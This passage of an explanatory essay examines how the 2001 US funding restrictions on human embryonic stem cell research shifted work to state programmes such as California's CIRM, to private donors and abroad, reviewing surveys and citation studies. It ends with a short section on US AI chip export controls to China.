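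Charities and wealthy donors also funded stem cell research. For *Stepping Into and Out of the Void* (2015), Weinryb and Bubela interviewed 34 people from 21 American funders. Several said they had paid for hESC research because the federal government would not, and two charities ran their own laboratories. Some cut back once state money arrived, because their contributions no longer made much difference. State grants partly replaced private money that had replaced federal money, so adding all of it together would exaggerate the response to the policy.

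### Proposition 71 and the other state programmes

California made by far the largest commitment. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71 by 59% to 41%. It allowed the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research, at about $300 million a year for ten years, and created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) to hand out the money. With interest, the total cost would be about $6 billion over 30 years. CIRM could fund the derivation of new stem cell lines. Scientists from outside California would review the applications to limit conflicts of interest.

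In *Follow the Money*, Russo (2005) describes the origins of the campaign for Proposition 71. Robert Klein, who led it, had a child with diabetes, as did two Hollywood producers who supported it. Irv Weissman, a Stanford scientist, traced the idea to a 2002 National Academy of Sciences report, which argued that cloning could produce stem cell lines for studying particular diseases. The NIH guidelines of 2000 had excluded lines made by cloning, so Proposition 71 also promised money for work that neither Clinton nor Bush had been willing to fund.

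Still, the federal policy was probably necessary for the measure to pass. "Without George Bush, this agency would not exist," David Jensen, who runs a blog about CIRM, told KFF Health News for *The Last Decade's Culture Wars*.

Anti-abortion and anti-tax groups soon sued, arguing that the measure violated the state constitution, and CIRM could not sell its bonds while the cases went on. In April 2006 it made its first grants, $12.1 million for training. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger then arranged a $150 million loan from the state, and private donors and foundations pledged another $45 million in loans. In August CIRM announced a second round of grants, worth $151.5 million.

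Other states promised much smaller sums, and only New Jersey made grants before California did. The table is based on *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) and shows the situation in October 2006.

| State | Commitment | First grants | Total promised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Jersey | June 2004 | December 2005 ($5 million) | About $20 million |
| California | November 2004 | April 2006 ($12.1 million) | $3 billion over 10 years |
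| Connecticut | June 2005 | Expected December 2006 ($20 million) | $100 million over 10 years |
| Illinois | July 2005 | April 2006 ($10 million) | $15 million |
| Maryland | April 2006 | Not yet scheduled | $15 million |

Massachusetts had passed a law, over its governor's veto, confirming that the research was legal. Levine lists no state funding there, but *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counts it among the states that began funding in 2005 or 2006. New York's proposals stalled in 2006, and its programme began a year or two later.

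The first state grants came 52 months after Bush's speech, more than halfway through the 91 months the policy lasted. Until then, a scientist who wanted to study a new line had to find a private donor. Measurements of displacement therefore depend on the year chosen, since there was almost no state money in 2004 and a great deal in 2008.

State politicians wanted jobs as well as medical progress. Supporters of Proposition 71 commissioned a study that predicted California would gain between $6.4 billion and $12.6 billion, and a similar report predicted that New Jersey would gain $1.4 billion from a $380 million programme. Daniel Perry, who led a coalition of patient groups and universities, told Russo that after California's vote the argument in other states had shifted from the moral status of embryos to economic development. Some of these states were therefore responding to California's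 vote as much as to the federal funding limits.

### How much of the lost federal money the states replaced

From 2007 onwards, six states together spent more each year on human embryonic stem cell research than the federal government did, according to Georgia Tech's *States Now Fund Majority of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, which describes Aaron Levine's database of their grants. By the end of 2009, the six had made nearly 750 grants worth about $1.3 billion, as The Burrill Report notes.

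Only part of this money paid for hESC research. Connecticut gave 97% of its grants to the field and California 75%, but New Jersey and New York gave only 21%. The total also included new buildings and equipment.

More surprisingly, few of the state grants went to projects that were clearly ineligible for NIH money under Bush's rules. The share was less than a fifth even in California and Connecticut, which supported the most research on new lines. The true share may be higher, since Levine counted only the clear cases. He and his colleagues suggested that scientists may have kept to the old lines because newer ones could be hard to obtain, patents could be an obstacle, and results from well-known lines might carry more weight with other scientists.

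These figures support two very different estimates of displacement. If displaced work means only experiments that the policy excluded from federal funding, less than a fifth of the state grants qualify. Assuming these grants were of average size, they account for less than $260 million of the $1.3 billion over about four years. If displaced work means everything that states funded because of the policy, most of the hESC grants probably count, since the programmes would hardly have existed otherwise.

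On the broader definition, the displacement rate may well have exceeded 100% by 2007, at least in dollars. Vakili and colleagues cite an estimate that states provided $250 million for hESC research that year. After Obama lifted the policy, annual NIH spending rose by $38 million, from $88 million in 2008 to an estimated $126 million in 2011. That increase is a rough guide to how much the policy had kept the NIH from spending each year. Even if half of the states' $250 million went to buildings or other kinds of stem cells, the rest was more than three times the NIH increase.

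One weakness of this comparison is that the states were already paying for much of the field by 2011, so scientists may have asked the NIH for less than they would have without state programmes. State money also came late, and a grant in 2007 could not make up for the time a scientist had lost since 2001.

The state programmes also drew in new people. The share of their grantees who had never had NIH money for stem cell research ranged from 41% in California to 71% in Maryland. Levine wondered how many of these scientists were committed to the field and how many had described their existing work in terms of stem cells to qualify for a grant. Paul Sanberg, a stem cell researcher, argued that the federal policy had increased total funding by mobilising states, companies and donors (*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*).

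### The programmes after 2009

Several states kept funding stem cell research after Obama reopened federal funding in 2009. Maryland was still spending between $9 million and $12 million a year in the mid-2010s, and Minnesota created a $50 million programme in 2014. By then few scientists needed a state grant to get around a federal limit, so economic motives probably explain more of this spending.

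State money was less dependable than federal money. New Jersey reconsidered a plan to spend $450 million when its finances worsened, according to the Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research*.

CIRM spent about $180 million a year over its first decade, well below the planned $300 million. One reason was that few groups in California were doing stem cell research at the start, according to The Scientist's *Stem Cell Funding Agency CIRM Is Nearly Out of Funds*. Critics complained that it had produced no cures, and in 2012 the Institute of Medicine pointed out that most of its grants went to institutions with members on its board. The original money had nearly run out by 2019. In November 2020, voters approved another $5.5 billion by 51% to 49% (BioEdge's *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine gets a second lease on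 life*).

In June 2026 California's stem cell agency, CIRM, approved a research budget of $662 million for the coming year, its largest ever, covering gene therapy as well as stem cells (CIRM (2026)). By its own count, it had by then awarded about $5 billion, and its managers were proposing to spread its remaining money over eight years instead of six. According to CIRM, the FDA approved the first treatment that the agency had helped to fund, for a rare immune disease, in March 2026. *A California Question* (Jensen (2026)) reports that some scientists accuse the agency of neglecting good research in favour of its new priorities.

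The restriction lasted less than eight years, but it helped create CIRM, which has outlived it by more than 17. Most of CIRM's spending since 2009 is not displaced research in the strict sense, because the restriction no longer prevents any research, though the spending might never have happened without it.

### Scientists who left

The most famous departure was Roger Pedersen's. A leading stem cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, he moved to Cambridge in England in 2001. Newspapers reported his decision in July, several weeks before Bush's speech, though people often cite his move as an effect of Bush's policy. He wanted public support for his hESC research, and nobody knew then whether the new administration would allow any. The British parliament had approved such research a few months earlier.

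Pedersen thought the policy confirmed his fears. He compared it to President Kennedy promising a trip to the moon using only existing rockets, according to *Scientists Worry About Bush Stem Cell Policy*, a news report from the time. The report also described fears that more scientists would leave for Britain, Canada and Israel. Pedersen's case is good evidence that uncertainty about federal policy could drive a scientist abroad, but weaker evidence about the policy itself. He might have moved to Britain even under the Clinton guidelines, because scientists there could also derive new lines with public support.

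Singapore actively recruited foreign scientists, and its government paid for research on surplus embryos. Ariff Bongso, a stem cell pioneer at the National University of Singapore, told Russo that he had never seen a government give the field so much support. But Singapore's best-known recruits are weak evidence of an American exodus. Alan Colman, who had helped clone Dolly the sheep, came from Britain, where the rules were already liberal. Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins left an American government laboratory for Singapore in 2006, but they were known mainly for studying cancer genes in mice.

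After Proposition 71 passed, Austin Smith in Edinburgh warned that Europe's best researchers would go to California, and Alan Trounson in Melbourne expected Australia's to do the same. Trounson later moved to California to run CIRM.

### Levine's surveys

Individual cases cannot show whether stem cell scientists were unusually likely to leave. Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, tried to find out by surveying them and a comparison group of biomedical scientists in less controversial fields.

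| | Stem cell scientists | Other biomedical scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of survey | September–October 2005 | January 2006 |
| People contacted | 1,033 | 3,751 |
| Usable responses | 365 (35%) | 1,029 (27%) |
| Laboratory heads likely to leave their institution within three to four years | 34% | 21% |
| Share of reported job offers that were in California | 34% | 11% |

Heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have had a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad, according to excerpts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). About 12% had received offers from both the United States and abroad.

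The foreign offers are weak evidence of a brain drain. Laboratory heads made up 57% of the 365 respondents, so the 12% of them with foreign offers were only about 25 people. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* reports Levine's caution that this was too few for firm conclusions. Scientists who received offers did not necessarily move, and those thinking of leaving may have been more willing to answer the survey. Universities everywhere also compete for people in a fashionable field, whatever its funding rules.

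The survey covered all kinds of stem cell research, and only about 35% of respondents had worked with human embryonic cells. Of the junior stem cell scientists, 21% named a foreign country as their preferred destination, compared with 7% of other junior scientists. Levine thought this was probably because so many of the stem cell scientists had come from abroad.

His evidence that policy mattered is stronger for moves between states. He asked laboratory heads to rate their chance of leaving on a scale from one to ten, and adjusted the answers for age, tenure and other factors. Working in a state that restricted embryo research or cloning raised a stem cell scientist's rating by about 1.1 points. Among scientists who used human embryonic cells or expected to, 89% put California among their three preferred states. But only 15% of laboratory heads called state funding the most important reason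 to move, while 37% chose the strength of the collaborator network.

California would have appealed to many of these scientists even without Proposition 71, since it already had strong universities and a large biotechnology industry. Capitol Weekly reported that critics made this point when the job-offer results came out. Levine thought jobs in California were keeping some researchers from leaving the country.

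A later survey suggests that scientists who stayed may have changed their plans instead. In November 2010, soon after a court had briefly halted federal funding, Levine asked 370 American scientists how the uncertainty was affecting them. Fifty (about 14%) were delaying hESC research and 34 (about 9%) were moving away from it, according to California Healthline's *Survey*. These scientists were responding to a lawsuit, not to Bush's policy, but their answers show how a restriction can reduce research even when scientists don't move abroad.

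The evidence for the widely predicted brain drain consists of a few well-known departures, some job offers and many stated intentions. Members of Congress wrote to Bush in 2004 that researchers had already moved to countries like Britain, but they gave no numbers. There is better evidence that researchers moved to US states that welcomed the research, though Levine's surveys on this also mostly measured preferences and job offers.

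### Stem cells without embryos

The policy may also have encouraged the search for a method that did not need embryos, which Yamanaka's group in Kyoto found with mouse cells in 2006. The group identified genes active in early embryos, tried them in different combinations, and found that four were enough to reprogram an ordinary cell. In November 2007, the Kyoto group and a Wisconsin group both reported reprogramming human skin cells, using viruses to carry genes into the cells. Scientists call the reprogrammed cells induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells because they can develop into all the body's cell types.

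In June 2007 Bush ordered the health department to support ways of making such cells without harming embryos. The order came a year after the mouse result and five months before the human results, so it can hardly have prompted either.

The 2001 policy came early enough to have influenced Yamanaka and the Wisconsin group, but the link is weak. Yamanaka worked in Japan and did not need NIH permission to use new lines. If rules on embryos influenced him, they were more likely Japanese rules, since Vakili and colleagues class Japan among the countries that constrained hESC research. The Wisconsin group had less reason than most American researchers to look for a way around the policy, because its university owned five of the 21 approved lines.

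Apart from funding and ethics, scientists also wanted iPS cells because they could make them from a patient's own skin, and the patient's body might not reject tissue grown from them. Researchers had hoped to get matching cells through cloning, but that required human eggs, which were hard to obtain, and the South Korean group that claimed to have succeeded had faked its results.

The policy is more likely to have affected how quickly Americans took up the new method. Laboratories could use federal money to work on iPS cells and did not need a second set of equipment, which made the cells attractive to researchers who had struggled with the rules. Levine suggested that New York's programme, which began around the time of the discovery, gave so little of its money to hESC research partly because it favoured iPS cells. As a state programme, it was free to fund either kind, so the federal limits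 cannot fully explain its choice.

Induced pluripotent stem cells, which are made by reprogramming adult cells, did not immediately replace embryonic ones. The Congressional Research Service explained in 2009 that the viruses used to carry the reprogramming genes could cause cancer, and that scientists needed embryonic cells as a standard for checking the new ones. Federal spending on human embryonic stem cell research kept rising for several years after the discovery of induced cells.

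## What publication and citation studies found about stem cell research

Few American stem cell scientists left the country after 2001, but those who stayed may still have done less hESC research while foreigners did more. Researchers have tested this using the dates and authors' addresses on scientific papers. Some studies find that American work fell more than a third below the expected level, while others find that it kept pace with comparable fields. These studies are still the best causal evidence on either restriction, because most compare hESC research with a field the policy did not restrict.

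### The first counts

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, searched a citation index for papers from November 1998 to the end of 2004. Of the 1,392 papers they found, only 132 used or derived human embryonic stem cells. They rated the journals of 108 papers from 2002 to 2004, of which 32 came from American teams, 53 from foreign teams and 23 from international collaborations. They concluded that the United States was falling behind.

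The count alone does not support that conclusion, because it compares one country with the rest of the world. Americans write less than half of the papers in many unrestricted fields. Some other figures were also reassuring. Of the 74 institutions that published their first hESC paper in 2003 or 2004, 32 were American, and American papers appeared in more influential journals on average.

Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*, added two comparisons. He collected 1,112 research articles up to 2006 that cited Thomson's 1998 paper on isolating hESCs, 1,951 that cited the 1998 paper that introduced RNA interference (RNAi), and 19,096 that cited 50 other prominent 1998 papers in molecular biology and genetics. Americans wrote 36% of the hESC-related articles, 47% of the RNAi articles and 46% of those citing the other 50 papers.

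Americans wrote about 400 of the hESC-related articles, and foreigners wrote about 712. If foreigners would have written the same number anyway, Americans would have needed about 630 to match their 47% share in RNAi. The 11-point gap in share therefore represents a shortfall of roughly 37% in the number of American articles.

Levine pointed out that some of the missing work may have moved into American companies, where scientists have less reason to publish. Other specialists thought he relied too much on counting articles. Brian Salter of King's College London told Gawrylewski in *Policies stymie stem cell progress* that scientists in underperforming countries might be aiming for more prestigious journals. Lori Knowles of the University of Alberta wanted to know how many researchers each country had.

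### How Furman and colleagues built their comparison

Furman and colleagues used the same two fields but estimated the American shortfall year by year. They started from a June 2001 NIH report on stem cells, published two months before Bush's speech. The report listed 110 important papers, 17 of them on hESCs, and a citation database covered 16 of those 17. For RNAi, they used 51 papers from a list by Ambion, a company that sold RNAi products.

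They then counted the citations to each of these 67 core papers in every year from 1996 to 2007. They classified each citing paper as American or foreign by the address of its reprint author, who answers requests about the paper.

RNAi was a sensible comparison for hESC research because American laboratories pioneered both fields at about the same time, and scientists thought them similarly important in 2001. The techniques also have little in common, so hESC scientists could not easily switch to RNAi. If they had, the policy would have increased American RNAi research, and the comparison would have exaggerated the loss.

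In simplified form, their equation is:

> ln(expected citations) = A + Y + G + b × (hESC, after 2001) + c × (hESC, after 2001, American)

- A is a separate number for each core paper, because some papers attract more citations than others throughout their lives.
- Y is the effect of the calendar year. Furman and colleagues estimate it separately for American and foreign citations, so it absorbs the general growth of science abroad.
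- G is the effect of the core paper's age, since citations usually rise for a few years and then fall. It also differs between American and foreign citations.
- b is the change in citations to hESC papers, relative to RNAi papers, that American and foreign authors have in common.
- c is the additional change for American authors, which is the estimate of the policy's effect.

Each bracketed term equals 1 when its description applies and 0 otherwise. (The full version treats 2001 separately and uses a negative binomial model, which is standard for counts that vary a lot.) Because the equation predicts a logarithm, e^c is the ratio of actual American citations to expected ones. The estimate of c for 2002 to 2007 is −0.530, and e^−0.530 is 0.59, so American citations were 41% below the expected level.

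An example with invented numbers shows what the method does.

| Citations per year | American, before | Foreign, before | American, after | Foreign, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNAi core papers | 200 | 200 | 600 | 900 |
| hESC core papers | 100 | 100 | 120 | 300 |

In RNAi research, the ratio of American to foreign citations falls from one to two thirds. The method assumes that hESC research would have followed the same path without the policy, so with 300 foreign hESC citations, the expected American number is 200. The actual number is 120, which is 40% lower than expected, even though it rose from 100.

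### The yearly estimates

Furman and colleagues found that, overall, American human embryonic stem cell research was 35 to 40% below the level they expected. The table shows their yearly estimates, with ranges calculated from the standard errors they report.

| Year | American citations as a share of the expected number | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | 86% | 25–297% |
| 1999 | 64% | 38–106% |
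| 2000 | 89% | 58–136% |
| 2001 | 49% | 30–79% |
| 2002 | 42% | 28–65% |
| 2003 | 40% | 30–53% |
| 2004 | 67% | 49–91% |
| 2005 | 74% | 59–93% |
| 2006 | 66% | 48–90% |
| 2007 | 79% | 53–120% |

American work was less than half the expected level for three years, then recovered about halfway in one year. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant, but the gap may not have closed, because the uncertainty range for 2007 still includes a shortfall of nearly half.

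The drop in 2001 seems too early to be an effect of Bush's policy. Furman and colleagues put the time from starting a project to publishing it at six months to a year, so most papers that appeared in 2001 came from projects that began before his speech, and many began before anyone knew who had won the election. They attribute the early drop to uncertainty about federal funding, and concede that this uncertainty may have done more harm than the policy itself. But uncertainty that began with the election could hardly have affected papers published in the first few months of 2001.

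The equation also has no term for a difference between the two fields before 2001, so it assumes there was none. But the estimates for 1998 to 2000 are all below 100%. In the raw data through 2001, Americans wrote 50% of the papers citing the hESC core from the nine leading countries, compared with 59% for RNAi.

Taking the 1998 to 2000 average of about 79% as the normal level reduces the shortfall in 2003 from 60% to about 50%, and the average shortfall for 2004 to 2007 from 29% to about 10%. This correction is rough because the early estimates are very imprecise, but it suggests that the deep drop up to 2003 is much more certain than the later gap.

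Furman and colleagues also tried other comparisons.

| Comparison | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNAi, by address of the reprint author | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| RNAi, counting a paper as American if any author was | −51% | −52% | −27% |
| Neighbouring papers in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Stem cell research on animals or adult tissue | −28% (not significant) | −36% | +5% (not significant) |

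The neighbouring papers appeared next to the hESC papers in the same journal issues, so they match for date and prestige, but they can be about anything, including physics. Other stem cell research is closer in subject, but Furman and colleagues distrust it as a comparison because many laboratories worked on several kinds of stem cell and could shift between them. This comparison would overstate the loss if Americans moved from human embryonic cells to mouse cells, and understate it if the policy discouraged American stem cell scientists in general.

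All four comparisons agree that American work fell behind in 2002 and 2003. They disagree about whether it was still behind from 2004 onwards.

### Which Americans recovered first

Human embryonic stem cell (hESC) research at the 25 leading American research universities fell short of its expected level by an average of about 33%, compared with 46% at other American institutions. At the leading universities, hESC work fell in 2002 and 2003 and then returned almost to the expected level. At the other institutions, it started falling in 2001 and had not fully recovered by 2007.

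Furman and colleagues interviewed scientists and came to think that access to private money explained the difference. Harvard set up its Stem Cell Institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. Universities without rich donors depended more on the NIH. The timing fits this explanation, because the recovery began in 2004, more than a year before any state made a grant.

American scientists with foreign partners also did well. The number of joint papers fell below the expected level in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number by Americans alone fell further. Part of the recovery therefore came from work that American laboratories shared with laboratories abroad. Counts by country do not show who handled which cells, so they cannot be used to work out how much of the shared work had left the United States.

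The policy thus reduced hESC research in the United States for a time and also changed where in the country it was done. A scientist at a university without donors could lose a project while Harvard expanded, and the national total would not show this.

### Counts that found no lasting gap

Furman and colleagues counted 442 papers published by American authors up to the end of 2001 that cited the core hESC papers. A study that included only research on hESCs themselves counted 14 American papers in the same period. Most of the citing papers must therefore have been about something else, such as mouse cells or the prospects for new treatments.

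Vakili and colleagues counted hESC papers directly by searching Scopus, a database of scientific articles. They found 1,847 up to 2010, along with 13,813 papers on RNAi and about 64,000 on other stem cells from 1999 onwards. When a paper had authors in several countries, they credited each country.

Americans had 34% of the hESC publications, 34% of those on RNAi and 29% of those on other stem cells. Vakili and colleagues concluded that the 2001 policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American hESC research. They saw a lag in the early years, but only 42 hESC papers appeared worldwide in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so the lag hardly affects a total that comes mostly from the end of the decade.

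Löser, Schirm and colleagues (2010), a German group, used an even narrower definition in *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research*. They checked nearly 6,000 search results by hand and kept only the 989 papers up to 2008 that reported experiments on human embryonic stem cells. Americans wrote 41% of these, and their share had stayed near 40% for six years.

Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012) extended the group's earlier count in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*. They found an American share of 41.2% for 2002 to 2006 and 41.6% for 2007 to 2011. Scientists cited American papers 12.6 times a year, against an average of 9.5. The group wrote that its data "clearly refutes" a relative decline in American productivity.

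A steady share refutes the idea that the United States was falling further behind each year. It does not show that the policy had no effect, because the share might have been higher without it. The group's figures for induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which scientists make without embryos, suggest that it would have been. Americans wrote 67% of the iPS papers in 2008 and still wrote 49% in 2011, when their share of hESC papers was 41%. But iPS research was a new field that several American laboratories had helped pioneer, so it is not an ideal comparison either.

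Löser and colleagues also criticised the use of RNAi as a comparison. Any molecular biologist could take up RNAi with ordinary skills, whereas hESC research needed rare cells and people trained to keep them alive. By itself, this difference seems to explain only why hESC research grew more slowly everywhere. It would bias the American estimate if other countries had a larger share of the trained people at the start. They may have, since laboratories in Israel, Australia and Singapore were among the first to work with the cells.

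Data on cell lines help explain why the policy may have prevented fewer experiments than people expected. About 75% of American hESC papers used at least one of the University of Wisconsin's lines, all of which were eligible for federal money. The figure was the same in Britain and 90% in Canada, although scientists in both countries were free to choose newer lines. Many researchers preferred the Wisconsin lines because others had already used them. For those researchers, the federal policy excluded cells they might not have chosen anyway.

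### The work of deriving new lines

If the policy did more harm to some kinds of hESC research than others, a total could conceal it. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, sorted 993 hESC papers from 1998 to 2008 by subject. They placed 618 under differentiation, the study of how stem cells turn into nerve, heart and other cells. Another 180 concerned medical uses, and only 94 concerned derivation. (A paper could belong to more than one group.)

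| Period | US share of all hESC research | US share of derivation | US share of RNAi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998–2001 | 22% | 25% | 47% |
| 2002–2005 | 30% | 14% | 39% |
| 2006–2008 | 31% | 27% | 34% |

American scientists' share of human embryonic stem cell research rose overall, while their share of RNA interference research fell. Their share of research on deriving new stem cell lines nearly halved after 2001 and then recovered. Moon and Cho conclude that the funding limits held back the research they targeted but not the rest of the field.

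The derivation column is based on very few papers. Between the first two periods, the American share fell from 2 of 8 to 5 of 36, counting a paper once for each country involved. The 25% starting point is therefore based on two papers, and the number of American derivation papers more than doubled even though the share fell. The comparison within 2002 to 2005 is more convincing. Americans had a 30% share of all hESC research, and the same share of derivation credits would have been about 11 of the 36 rather than 5. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

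It is less clear that Bush's policy was responsible, since the Dickey-Wicker amendment already barred federal money for derivation.

Between 1998 and 2008, 26 of 37 American derivation papers (70%) had a foreign co-author, compared with 37% in differentiation and 23% in RNAi. This is a reasonable sign that some derivation work moved partly abroad. During the recovery after 2005, 20 of the 30 American papers had foreign co-authors.

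### Why the results differ

The studies agree better about hESC research than about what to compare it with.

| Study | Period | US share of hESC work | US share of the comparison field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levine | 1998–2006 | 36% | 47% (RNAi) |
| Moon and Cho | 1998–2008 | 30% | 47% falling to 34% (RNAi) |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1999–2010 | 34% | 34% (RNAi) |
| Löser and colleagues | 2007–2011 | 42% | 67% falling to 49% (iPS cells) |

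Levine puts the American share of hESC work at 36%, and Vakili and colleagues put it at 34%. They reach opposite conclusions because their figures for RNAi, the comparison field, differ by 13 points. Levine counted articles that cited the founding RNAi paper and stopped in 2006. Vakili and colleagues counted all RNAi papers and continued to 2010, by which time the technique had spread widely and China alone had 13% of the publications. Stopping earlier or counting only work close to the founding paper produces a higher American share of RNAi, and so a larger shortfall in hESC research.

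A ten-year total can also look almost normal despite a large shortfall in the early years. Suppose American scientists published half the expected number of papers for three years and nearly the full number for the next seven. If most of the decade's papers appeared in its last few years, the early shortfall would barely lower the total. The yearly estimates and the total to 2010 could therefore both be right.

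Counting only hands-on hESC research gives a cleaner measure, but scientists published so little of it before 2001 that there is almost no baseline. Taken literally, Moon and Cho's first table would mean that the policy helped the United States, since its hESC share rose while its RNAi share fell. But that result depends on 14 American papers from the field's first three years. Citations give a much larger sample from before the policy but include a lot of work that did not use the cells.

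The policy and the uncertainty around it probably set American hESC research back substantially for about three years, with most of the gap closed by 2007. The estimate of 35 to 40% is probably too high for the whole period to 2007, given the gap that already existed and the weaker results from other comparisons. A lasting loss in derivation is possible, but the evidence for it comes from very few papers.

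### Countries that restricted the research by law

The American policy controlled one source of funding, while other countries limited the research itself, whoever paid for it. Germany and Italy barred scientists from deriving new lines, though German scientists could import older ones. Vakili and colleagues compared ten "constrained" countries with 34 "flexible" ones.

| | hESC | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNAi |
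| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| All flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| All constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Germany | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| France | 2% | 4% | 4% |

The constrained countries' share of hESC research was less than half their share of the other two fields. This gap is much larger than any study found for the United States over the whole decade, and it is the best evidence here that a restriction can prevent research where it applies. *Countries' Biomedical Publications and Attraction Scores*, a separate study of the PubMed database, found the same pattern. Germany and Italy gave hESC research some of the least attention relative to their other work, and attention rose as national rules became more permissive.

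Studies disagree about how to classify Japan. Vakili and colleagues call it constrained, and Levine noted complaints about Japanese bureaucracy. But Moon and Cho count it as permissive, and a laboratory in Kyoto derived cell lines that other Japanese scientists used. If Japan were moved to the flexible group, the constrained countries would still have a smaller share of hESC research (about 7%) than of RNAi research (15%) or other stem cell research (19%).

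The laws may not have caused the whole difference. Levine found that Japan and France also underperformed in RNAi, which suggests that their research systems were generally slow to adopt new techniques. A country whose voters want strict embryo laws may also have fewer scientists who want to do this research. There is also no period without the laws to use as a comparison. Löser and colleagues point out that Germany's output grew after 2007 under one of the strictest regimes.

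From 2002 to 2010, American scientists wrote 3.9 hESC papers with partners in flexible countries for every one with a partner in a constrained country, compared with 1.5 in the other fields. Vakili and colleagues suggest that the scientists used these partnerships to get around the restrictions at home.

The ratio of 3.9 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it mostly reflects where the foreign hESC scientists were. Flexible countries produced about 4.9 times as much hESC research as constrained ones, and about 1.5 times as much in the other two fields. Americans who chose foreign partners at random would have had similar ratios. The partnerships may well have helped.

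### Which American states published more

State money came too late to have started the 2004 recovery, but it seems to have affected where Americans did the work. Vakili and colleagues grouped the states by when they began to fund hESC research. Publications followed similar paths in all the groups until about 2007, then rose quickly in the states that had begun funding in 2005 or 2006 and fell in the states that never did. California ended up with 30% of American hESC publications and Massachusetts with 12%.

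California and Connecticut were already strong in biology, so their stem cell research might have grown without state funding. Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states* describes a study that accounted for this by comparing each state's share of stem cell papers with its share in other fields. In 2012 and 2013, 42% of American papers related to human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) had a Californian author, compared with 18% of cancer papers. More than half of the Californian hESC papers acknowledged state funding, as did about two thirds of those from Connecticut, which had hardly any hESC research before its programme began.

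Maryland and New York also paid for stem cell research, but neither had an unusually large share of the papers, and only about 3% of them acknowledged state money. The programmes may have kept these states from losing ground to California. A later study, *State performance in pluripotent and adult stem cell research, 2009-2016*, did find an unusually large share in Maryland, and also in Wisconsin. Vakili and colleagues do not count Wisconsin among the states that funded the research, but Thomson had isolated the first cells there, so existing expertise evidently mattered as well as money.

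Some of the research California paid for may have moved from other states rather than from NIH funding, since publications were falling in states that offered no money of their own. A national total cannot show which of these happened.

### Whether the policy caused the growth abroad

None of these studies gives a displacement rate, because they measure the American shortfall against foreign work. In the invented example that illustrated the equation, Americans have 120 citations and foreigners 300 after the policy, and the RNAi figures imply that Americans should have two thirds as many as foreigners. The displacement rate depends on how many of the 300 foreign citations would have existed without the policy.

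| Foreign citations due to the policy | Expected American citations | American loss | Displacement rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −30 | 220 | 100 | −30% |
| 0 | 200 | 80 | 0% |
| 30 | 180 | 60 | 50% |
| 48 | 168 | 48 | 100% |

The observed numbers are the same in all four cases. If some of the foreign growth was displacement, the standard calculation also overstates the American loss.

The equation of Furman and colleagues has an additional term for American authors, so the term b measures the change in foreign citations of hESC papers relative to foreign citations of RNAi papers. For 2002 to 2007 it implies an increase of about 8%, but the standard error is so large that the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 44% to a doubling.

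Some direct testimony comes from a doctoral thesis by Dominique McMahon, quoted by Vakili and colleagues. McMahon interviewed people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil, and several told her that their countries had chosen the field strategically because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue hESC research. In that case, research would have been displaced to these countries without researchers relocating.

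The publication figures do not suggest that China gained much, since it had 6% of hESC publications but 13% of those on RNAi. Israel and Singapore seem more likely to have gained, as their share of hESC publications was four times their share of RNAi publications. But both had an early start. Israelis were the reprint authors of four of the 16 core hESC papers published before the policy, only one fewer than Americans, and one of the field's pioneers was already based in Singapore.

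All these counts also miss any work that companies such as Geron did not publish, so they may understate how much research stayed in the United States. Vakili and colleagues leave the effects on patents, licensing and drug development to later research.

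## What has happened to AI work under export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China, and for 18 days in June 2026 it also barred foreigners from using two American AI models. The chip controls pushed some Chinese computing into rented data centres abroad and changed how at least one Chinese company built its models. The June order prompted a burst of announcements from foreign companies and governments, but most of the projects behind them had started before the order.

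The chip controls restrict American sellers, but they are meant to slow AI work in China. The prevented work is therefore what Chinese developers would have done with the chips they could not get, and the displaced work is what they or others did elsewhere instead.

### What the chip controls cover

Training a large AI model requires an enormous amount of arithmetic, done on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Under rules that the US Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022, exporters needed a licence to sell a chip to China if it exceeded limits on both calculating speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, therefore needed a licence to sell its best ones, the A100 and H100, to Chinese customers. The rules also covered equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese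 factories produce them.

A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded the limits on both calculating speed and data exchange, so Nvidia designed the H800 for China to stay under the data-exchange limit. It calculated about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Chinese companies could buy it legally for about a year, until the department dropped the data-exchange test in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, which calculated much more slowly.

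Washington later approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200, which outperforms Chinese chips. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), a critique of American policy, says Beijing discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying it to create demand for domestic chips. Part of the shortage in 2026 was therefore Beijing's choice, though Beijing might have been more willing to rely on Nvidia if the United States had never cut off supplies.

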